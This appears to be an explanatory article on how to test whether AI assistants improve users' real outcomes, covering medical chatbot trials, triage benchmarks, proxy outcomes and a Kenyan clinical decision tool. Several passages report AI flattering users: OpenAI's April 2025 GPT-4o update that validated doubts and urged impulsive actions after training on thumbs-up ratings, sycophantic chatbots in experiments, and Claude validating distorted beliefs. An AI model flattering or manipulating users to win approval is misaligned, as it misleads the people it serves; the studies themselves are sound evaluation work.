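# Verifying that AI systems improve outcomes for their users, and auditing optimisation that people cannot check by hand

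## What it takes to show that an AI system helps its users

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts plans, writes code or carries out tasks for its user. Most assistants now run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Developers judge an assistant mainly by its outputs, meaning the answers, plans or actions it produces. They score the outputs on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, or collect users' ratings. Ratings are a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for the thing of interest. But a claim that an assistant helps its users is about outcomes, meaning what happens to those users afterwards, such as whether they recover, learn the skill or keep their money. Testing that claim requires measuring the outcome, or something as close to it as possible, and comparing it with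 what would have happened without the assistant.

Medical researchers have long made this kind of comparison for drugs, and many patients now ask chatbots medical questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

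### The Oxford trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a trial run from the University of Oxford, tested whether chatbots help people make that decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that each scenario could plausibly indicate.

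The team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each had a different chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, which covered an earlier version of the paper. Using a chatbot made people worse at identifying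 what might be wrong and made no significant difference to their choice of action.

### From output to outcome

For an assistant to benefit its user, the user has to describe the problem, understand the answer, and decide what to do about it, and the decision then has to change what happens. Bean and colleagues could see two of these steps fail because they had the transcripts. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

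| Model | Model alone, with the full scenario | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Part of the first drop came from what users left out. The researchers read a random sample of 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors deal with this by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the problem the "preformulation gap" and cites a classic outpatient study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants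 described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The second drop happened after the models had already shown participants a correct answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

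How much of an LLM's accuracy is lost when people work with it depends a good deal on the user. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with an LLM gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% without one. Practising doctors gained less in *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, a UK study, scoring 73.7% with an LLM and 66.3% with conventional resources. Even with the LLM, they scored 21.3 percentage points below the LLM working alone, and they had asked it only 30% of the case questions directly.

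People can also rely too much on a model's answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians used an LLM on skin cases without being told that some of its answers were wrong. Their accuracy rose, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong.

None of these studies tracked participants' health. The Oxford participants were paid £2.25 to act out a script. A real patient may choose the right course of action and then fail to get an appointment, or choose the wrong one and recover anyway. This last link, from decision to outcome, has the least evidence. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review, found that experiments and surveys on self-triage relied largely on what people said they intended to do, not on whether they followed the advice or sought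 care.

Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes for a trial with people, and neither reliably predicted how people did. First, they scored the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Second, they replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their scores for naming conditions in a scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

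### What newer models may have changed

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced all three they tested. A better model might well fix both problems by asking for the missing symptoms and committing to a clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit. Their figures are therefore a poor estimate of what an assistant does for people at the end of 2026, though they remain good evidence that a high benchmark score alone does not show that a model helps its users.

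No one seems to have published a repeat with current models. The closest is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology that enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. It compared DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, with an ordinary search engine, according to Veeva's listing, but the investigators do not appear to have published results. In July 2026 a team at Lahore University of Management Sciences began recruiting 220 people for *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, according to Tundra Space's listing. They are testing an interface that asks about the patient's history before it gives any advice, which directly addresses the first break, but the interface again uses GPT-4o.

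### How far a score depends on the test

Researchers have tested newer models mostly without users, and the results depend heavily on how the test is set up. Early in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the case required. Their exam-style prompts required the model to pick a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), use only the information in the message and ask no questions. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that people don't typically use the product this way and that it is designed for follow-up questions.

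Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of the failure rate came from the format. Their first experiment, released in March 2026, used 17 scenarios of their own and five models. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1% when patient-style messages and free-text answers replaced the exam format. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could answer in prose.

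Then they repeated the work on the 60 original cases with six models, holding the medical facts fixed, and the overall result was the opposite.

| Wording of the case | Answer as a single letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The earlier claim that natural conversation rescues performance was therefore withdrawn, leaving a narrower finding. The 51.6% is based on just four of the 60 cases. On those four, the six models' under-triage rate was 17% with the exact exam prompt, 50% with patient-style messages and free-text answers, and 21% with the same messages when the models had to answer with a letter. AI graders (models used in place of human reviewers) had put every free-text "miss" in category C, care within 24–48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department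 if, for example, a glucose reading came back high. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text answers included conditional advice of this kind, so the test was scoring initial replies as though they were final recommendations.

The models generated new answers for each format, so the experiment cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it. Either way, a figure that can triple with the answer format is weak evidence of what happens to patients.

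### A benefit is a difference

Good outcomes among an assistant's users are evidence of benefit only if there is something to compare them with. If Y(1) is a person's outcome with the assistant and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it, the benefit to that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these outcomes ever happens, and no amount of data about that person will reveal the other, which is called the counterfactual.

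The average benefit across a group is easier to estimate. Suppose four people fall ill and their recovery is scored out of ten a month later. The table shows both outcomes for each person, though in practice nobody could see both.

| Person | Without the assistant, Y(0) | With the assistant, Y(1) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| B | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| C | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| D | 2 | 4 | +2 |
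| Average | 5 | 6 | +1 |

A researcher who picks two of the four people at random, gives them the assistant and compares them with the other two could make any of six draws. The difference is 7 − 3 = 4 if A and B are picked, 2.5 for A and C, 0.5 for A and D, 1.5 for B and C, −0.5 for B and D, and −2 for C and D. The average of the six is exactly 1, the true average benefit. Random selection doesn't depend on how people would have fared without the assistant, so it doesn't systematically favour either group. A single draw from four people can still give a result far from the true average, so sample size matters, as does how many people take up the offer. With thousands of people, chance differences between the groups largely even out.

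Now let people choose for themselves, and suppose that A and B, who were going to do better in any case, are the ones who pick up the assistant. The users average 7 and the non-users 3. The gap of 4 looks like a large benefit, yet the assistant took a point from A and gave one to B, an average effect on its users of zero. The whole gap was there beforehand:

observed gap = average benefit to users + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0)) = 0 + (7 − 3) = 4.

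Collecting data on a million more people like these would make the estimate of 4 more precise without correcting the error. The error can also go the other way. If C and D, who are sicker, had been the users, they would have averaged 5 and the others 7, so the assistant would have looked harmful even though it raised both their scores by 2.

The size of a benefit also depends on what Y(0) stands for. In the Oxford trial it meant whatever people already used at home, so the trial did not test whether a chatbot is better than no help at all. The Lahore team is giving its control group standard GPT-4o, so it will measure what the new interface adds to a chatbot rather than what a chatbot adds to a web search. The team is also switching off the AI summaries in participants' search results so that people searching the web don't get help from AI as well.

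### Measuring outcomes and inspecting outputs

Measuring outcomes and inspecting outputs are separate jobs, and evidence from one often gets used as if it came from the other.

Comparing outcomes does not require understanding how the system works. Bean and colleagues did not need to know how GPT-4o arrives at an answer to find that people did no better with it. The same design would work on a system whose reasoning no human could follow, as long as people can still recognise the outcome.

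A trial measures average effects, which can hide harm to individuals. In the example above, a trial could correctly report a benefit of +1 without revealing that the assistant left A worse off. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If an assistant gives disastrous advice to one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of containing no such case, while a product with ten million users would harm around a thousand people. A trial's results are also specific to the version and population tested, and the Oxford results appeared about sixteen months after data collection ended. The scores alone do not show why people did badly.

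Reading the outputs can fill some of these gaps. The transcripts, but not the group averages, revealed the advice to lie down in a dark room with a suspected brain haemorrhage. A single such answer shows that a dangerous failure is possible and gives the developer something to fix.

Reviewers cannot learn Y(0), the outcome users would have had without the AI system, from its outputs, however carefully they read them. A reviewer who approved every answer the models gave on their own in the Oxford trial could not have known that people with a search engine did as well as or better than people using the models. Reviewers also apply their own standards. When a physician working with Fraile Navarro and colleagues reviewed 15 disputed answers, the action the physician thought appropriate fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6. Each additional conversation also adds to the work of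 reviewing, and Bean and colleagues read only 30 of 1,800 closely.

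## Choosing an outcome, and why user ratings are not enough

The benefit of an assistant is the difference between the user's outcome with it, Y(1), and without it, Y(0), but an evaluator still has to choose which outcome to measure. Suppose using an assistant for a term's maths homework raises a student's homework marks but lowers their score in an exam taken without it, and the student gives the assistant five stars. The evaluator could truthfully report a benefit if Y is the homework mark, a harm if Y is the exam score, or a satisfied user if Y is the rating.

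Before assigning anyone to a group, the people running a test have to decide what counts as better off, for whom, in whose judgement and after how long. "For whom" is easy to overlook because the person using the system is not always the person affected. If an unemployment office buys a tool that drafts letters, the staff are its users, but the letters affect claimants. The tool could save the staff an hour a day while giving claimants more forms to fill in.

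### Four ways to say that someone is better off

If a user asks an assistant whether to leave a job and how to find another, researchers could record at least four kinds of outcome.

| Kind of outcome | What they might record | When |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A thumbs-up, or a helpfulness score out of five | Straight after the conversation |
| Goals stated beforehand | Whether the user found a job with a shorter commute, having named that as the aim | On a date set in advance |
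| Endorsement on reflection | Whether the user, knowing how things went, would take the same advice again | Months later |
| Objective measures | Pay, hours worked, weeks out of work | Months or years later |

Satisfaction ratings are cheap and quick to collect, and some things only the user can report, such as whether an explanation was clear or the tone was insulting. For a product meant to entertain, satisfaction is close to being the outcome. But users usually rate advice before they find out how it worked, and without seeing the answer they would otherwise have had. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that a headache is harmless, the patient may well give it a thumbs-up because they don't yet know the answer was wrong.

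If users state their goals beforehand, they decide what matters before the assistant can influence them. Researchers can still analyse people with different aims together by measuring the share who reached their own goal. But people set vague or easy goals, and good advice sometimes changes a goal for the better. For example, someone who wanted help with a resignation letter may be better off asking for a raise. A stated goal also leaves out side effects that the user did not think to mention.

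When users reflect later, they can consider both the side effects and the change of mind, but the assistant may have changed them by then. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that a month of talking to a chatbot that acted like a friend made people keener to seek AI companionship in future. If they later approve of the chatbot, that is partly a result of having used it. False beliefs cause a similar problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs that Anthropic's assistant Claude had validated. Most of those users kept believing them and expressed no regret.

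Objective measures such as blood pressure, exam scores or income are harder to improve through flattery, and outsiders can check them. But they are slow and noisy. Income depends on so much besides an assistant's advice that a trial may need thousands of people to detect an effect. Choosing a measure also involves a judgement about what is good for people, since a user may earn more but hate the job. For loneliness or feeling understood, no measure is better than asking the user.

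An objective measure is usually the best main outcome when nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as recovering from an illness or passing an exam. If users' aims differ, a better default is to measure how far each user meets goals they stated beforehand. Ratings are worth collecting in either case, as a record of what using the assistant was like.

### The charge of paternalism

If people like an assistant and a researcher reports that it does them no good, the researcher seems to be putting their own values in place of the users'. An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some force. In it, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots about a personal situation. One was sycophantic, affirming whatever the user thought, one was neutral and one challenged the user.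 After trying all three, 54.6% said they would most want to continue with the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, but they tended to say that it understood them best, and it is not a mistake to want to feel understood.

Sharma and colleagues take the related view that each person has to discover their values for themselves. They think an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. An evaluator with a fixed list of what is good for people is open to the same criticism.

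Measuring an outcome leaves users free to decide for themselves. If a trial finds that a product lowers exam scores, they can read the result and keep using it. It is paternalistic when a developer or regulator acts on the result against users' wishes, and doing so needs a separate justification. Relying on ratings alone isn't neutral, because it counts a person's first reaction but ignores what they think a month later. The evidence against a rating is often another report from the same user, on a different question or at a later date.

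The objection does rule out choosing an outcome that users would not recognise as in their interest. Developers can mostly avoid this by asking users beforehand what they want from the assistant and how much accuracy they would give up for comfort. Some people will know all the results and still prefer the flattering chatbot. For them, satisfaction is a defensible outcome, and a developer can fairly say that they like the product, but not that it makes them healthier or better informed.

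### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days, although users had approved of it in testing. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

OpenAI trained its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each one shapes how the model behaves.

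For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people leave in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving the model's memory of the user and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In the usual checks, the new model did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. Thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that people liked the new model. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it.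 OpenAI weighed the unease of a few testers against the approval of its users and decided to launch the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

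An A/B test is a randomised comparison, and this one correctly showed which version people preferred. The problem was that OpenAI used that result to decide whether the new version was good for them. The company has since said it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the signal. It also did not report measuring whether users were harmed in those few days. The episode does show that favourable ratings did not reveal a change that OpenAI judged unacceptable once it saw the model in wide use.

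### Ratings set against other evidence

Sharma and colleagues studied the same problem in a much larger set of conversations, more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an LLM to classify each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, the user could hand moral judgements over to the AI, or the user could hand over personal actions, such as writing to a partner. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind got a thumbs-up more often than average.

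The researchers then looked at the smaller number of conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. Users who had taken on false beliefs again gave above-average ratings. Users who had acted, or judged someone, against their own values gave ratings well below average and often expressed regret in the transcripts. This is probably because people give lower ratings once they have noticed a mistake, which makes ratings least useful for the errors that are hardest for users to spot.

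This evidence is correlational. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users. Serious cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the most common severe type, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076%.

A bias in ratings does not automatically end up in a trained model, either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is trained to score replies roughly as people would and which developers use as a reward signal. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall, so selection neither amplified nor reduced the problem.

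A randomised trial gives a cleaner comparison between what users think of a tool and what it does. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run at Colorado's labour department with a team based at Stanford. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an examiner sends them follow-up questions. The team built a tool that suggested topics and drafted the questions. Eight examiners worked through past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, in a randomly assigned order. Reviewers from the department then compared pairs of the 788 drafts without knowing which ones the examiners had written with the tool.

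All eight examiners called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Yet it saved them an average of only 4 seconds per draft, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.8), and the reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with it (p = 0.37). Half the examiners thought it saved time. Software developers have similarly misjudged how much AI speeds up their work.

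Reviewers also compared the tool's unedited drafts with the questions the department had originally sent. They preferred the drafts in 54% of 90 comparisons and the originals in 31%. But they also preferred what the examiners in the trial wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These examiners may have been better than average, or had more time, or taken more care because they knew they were in a study. A department that relied on staff opinion and its own old records would have concluded that the tool worked.

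The trial involved only eight examiners, an unrepresentative group that managers helped to select, and the tool ran on a small model that is now well out of date. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do for the same office. It also measured only the quality of the examiners' questions, which is a proxy for a quicker or more accurate decision for claimants. The examiners' opinions still had some value. Two said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts those two wrote with it. Asking specifically what the tool did for them was more informative than asking generally whether it was useful.

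The choice of judge can matter even when everyone judges the same conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google team gave 802 US adults either a chatbot designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment or a plain one built on the same model. On average, patients and clinicians both favoured the specialised version. After using it, 73.8% of patients felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot. Clinicians who did not know the study's design rated 67.2% of the specialised chatbot's sessions comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain one's.

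However, the researchers found no significant correlation between the patients' and clinicians' scores for individual conversations. They were testing for at least a moderate correlation, so a weak one may exist. Even so, the patients' ratings would have given a developer little help in finding the clinically poor conversations. Neither set of scores measures what happened at the appointment. Only 59 of the people who answered the follow-up survey two weeks later had seen a clinician, which was too few to detect a difference between the groups.

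### How long to wait

An assistant can improve a person's work while they use it and leave them worse at the same work afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised trials that recruited 1,222 people. Everyone worked through a series of problems, and half or slightly more of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

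While they had the assistant, people solved more problems than the control group. The table shows the results for the last three problems, when nobody had the assistant.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
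| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could pass that bar by copying answers. This removed about 3% of the AI group and 25% of the control group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In the second trial, the researchers instead used a test taken before anyone had the assistant. Exclusions were then about equal, and the gap in problems solved fell from 16 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

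In the second trial, the loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for hints prevents the loss.

All of this took place within about 15 minutes, among people whose pay did not depend on getting the answers right. Some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. Whether the effect lasts until the next day is unknown. It matters only to people who will need to do the task unaided at some point, a group that includes most pupils learning fractions but few accountants.

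An assistant designed for teaching may do better. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial of study mode, a version of ChatGPT that guides students through material and checks their understanding. More than 300 college students prepared for two exams, using either study mode or ordinary web resources without AI summaries. In microeconomics, the students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in relative terms. In neuroscience, their scores were indistinguishable from the control group's, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

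These intention-to-treat effects compare everyone offered study mode with everyone who was not, however much they used it. The result is encouraging for one subject and inconclusive for the other, and it comes from an early analysis by OpenAI, which sells the product. Study sessions lasted a nominal 40 minutes. OpenAI notes that short tests can miss effects on persistence and motivation, and it is now working with the University of Tartu and Stanford on a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months.

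Ratings from a single session are even less informative for companionship and personal advice. Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, with jokes, displays of emotion and talk about itself. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold, formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the same period, participants became sadder about ending the conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

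People also felt about 2.5 points more positive after talking to a relationship-seeking version than to a distant one, but after a month their emotional health was no different. Emotional health combined standard questions on depression, anxiety and well-being. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. However, it compared one style of chatbot with another, so it does not show whether either style is better than no chatbot.

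Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar pattern with sycophancy. They analysed data from 1,364 of the 1,400 US adults they recruited. Most discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in twelve sessions over three weeks, and the rest had no chatbot. The sycophantic group found their chatbot more helpful and understanding than the neutral group found theirs, but reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, and the two groups' emotional well-being did not differ.

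The 0.19-point drop in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed that measure in advance as exploratory, not as a main outcome. Only one of their four main outcomes differed from the neutral group. People given the sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to take a problem to it, relative to friends and family. The researchers had picked topics on which the user might be doing something unwise, where flattery is most likely to do harm. The trial is better evidence that users can rate a chatbot highly without benefiting from it than that sycophancy does serious damage in three weeks.

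How long to wait therefore depends on the claim. A claim about skill needs a test without the assistant, preferably some days later. A claim about well-being needs a trial that lasts at least until the novelty wears off, which took weeks in Kirk and colleagues' data. None of these trials ran for much longer than a month, so they do not show what a year of daily use does.

### When a proxy is good enough

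Waiting years for the real outcome is often impractical, especially when developers replace their models every few months. Medical researchers face the same problem with slow diseases, and they have worked out what a proxy must do to stand in for an outcome. Under a definition the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, a test for an effect on the proxy must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a paper on how regulators assess proxies, reproduces this definition.

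*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the conditions that follow. The treatment has to affect both the proxy and the outcome, and the proxy has to be related to the outcome. The demanding condition is that, once the proxy is known, the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy).

Two people with the same value of the proxy should have the same chance of a good outcome, whether or not they had the treatment. If they don't, the treatment is affecting the outcome in a way that the proxy doesn't reflect.

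The standard example of a proxy that failed comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, people with many irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so doctors had reason to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomly assigned patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress to either a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, according to Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

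Prentice's condition therefore failed. If a patient's risk had depended only on their extra beats, a drug that reduced the beats would have reduced deaths. Deaths more than doubled, so the drugs must have affected patients in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still does harm.

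User ratings can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer updates an assistant and the share of users who leave a thumbs-up rises from 60% to 80%. The figures below are invented.

| | Old version | New version, if ratings are a valid proxy | New version, if flattery earns the extra approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who leave a thumbs-up | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Better off, among those users | 70% | 70% | 55% |
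| Better off, among the other users | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Better off, all users | 54% | 62% | 50% |

In the last column, approval has risen by 20 percentage points and the share of users who are better off has fallen by 4. Yet 55% of people who leave a thumbs-up are better off, compared with 30% of those who don't. A developer who checked only whether ratings go with good outcomes would find that they do and conclude that the update had helped. The failure is visible only when equally satisfied users of the two versions are compared. Among those who leave a thumbs-up, 70% of the old version's users are better off, compared with 55% of the new version's. This comparison requires measuring the real outcome at least once, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns people to the two versions.

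Few proxies would pass such a test in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Even passing wouldn't prove that a proxy is reliable, because, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out, something that affects both the proxy and the outcome can mislead the analysis. With an assistant, for example, a user's education might affect both how they rate an answer and what they manage to do with it.

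The condition is more useful for finding possible problems with a proxy. An evaluator can ask how a system might raise the proxy without improving the outcome, or change the outcome without moving the proxy. Flattering users is an obvious way to raise ratings without helping them. With measures of how well a clinician works, the problem may come later, between the clinician's work and the patient's outcome. In a trial at Kenyan clinics, the process of care improved, but the trial did not find better outcomes for patients.

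A proxy that works for one treatment can also fail for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness* notes. This is a serious limitation for AI, because each new version of a model is arguably a new treatment. Training a model to score well on the proxy makes the proxy even more likely to fail. A finding from one population also may not hold in another. CAST studied people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the trial's warning to patients it had not included, who had quite different heart conditions.

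### Fixing the outcome before seeing the data

Anyone who chooses the outcome after seeing the results can usually find one that looks good. If a product has no effect and its developer tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Colorado trial could have looked like a success if judged only by the examiners' opinions. The following checklist is for settling these matters before any data come in.

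1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the outcome, the people, the comparison and the date of measurement. "Students offered the tutor will score higher than students offered a web search, in an exam without AI four weeks later" is a claim that a trial can refute.
2. List everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, and say whose outcome counts as the main one.
3. Ask some intended users whether they recognise the outcome as something they want. If aims differ, record each person's goal before they first use the system.
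4. Choose one main outcome. Label everything else as secondary, including satisfaction.
5. Decide who will judge the outcome, and keep them from knowing who had the system.
6. Set the date of measurement by the claim and not by the product's release schedule. For skills, include a test without the assistant.
7. If the main outcome is a proxy, cite evidence that it has tracked the real outcome for a similar system and similar users, and list the ways in which it could fail. Two checklists from medicine cover the details, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* for the plan and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* for the write-up.
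8. State the smallest improvement that would be worth having, and the harms that would count against the system even if the main outcome improved.
9. Base any rule for excluding people on information collected before they had access to the system, as Liu and colleagues did in their second trial.
10. Decide what will happen if users love the system and the main outcome does not improve.
11. Publish the plan, with a date on it, somewhere that the developer cannot later edit.

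## Estimating the benefit with a randomised trial

In a randomised trial, any difference between the groups' outcomes is due either to luck or to the system. How well that difference measures the benefit depends on whom the investigators assign, what the other group gets, which outcome they count, how many people they enrol and how they handle people who ignore the system they are offered.

Two studies of AI Consult, a tool for clinicians in Kenya, made some of these choices differently. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic patient records. As a clinician fills in a record, GPT-4o checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can reject. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

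Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits and found that clinicians with an AI decision support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers to find out whether patients did better. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it, but the tool may well have helped anyway.

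### Whom to assign

Investigators can randomise individual users, the professionals who serve them, or whole sites such as schools and clinics. Randomising individuals gives the most precise estimate for a given number of people, but the estimate is biased if one person's assignment affects another's outcome, which is likely when professionals learn from the tool.

Penda's clinicians seemed to learn from the tool. At the start of the 2025 study, the first signal was red in about 45% of visits. By the end, the share had fallen to 35% for clinicians who could see the signals, but stayed at 45–50% for those whose records the tool checked without showing them any. If Penda had randomised patients instead of clinicians, the clinicians would have applied what they had learned to patients in the control group, and the benefit would have looked smaller than it was.

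Both studies therefore assigned each clinician to have the tool for all their patients or for none. This did not fully isolate the control groups from the tool. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI", and in the 2026 trial a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access.

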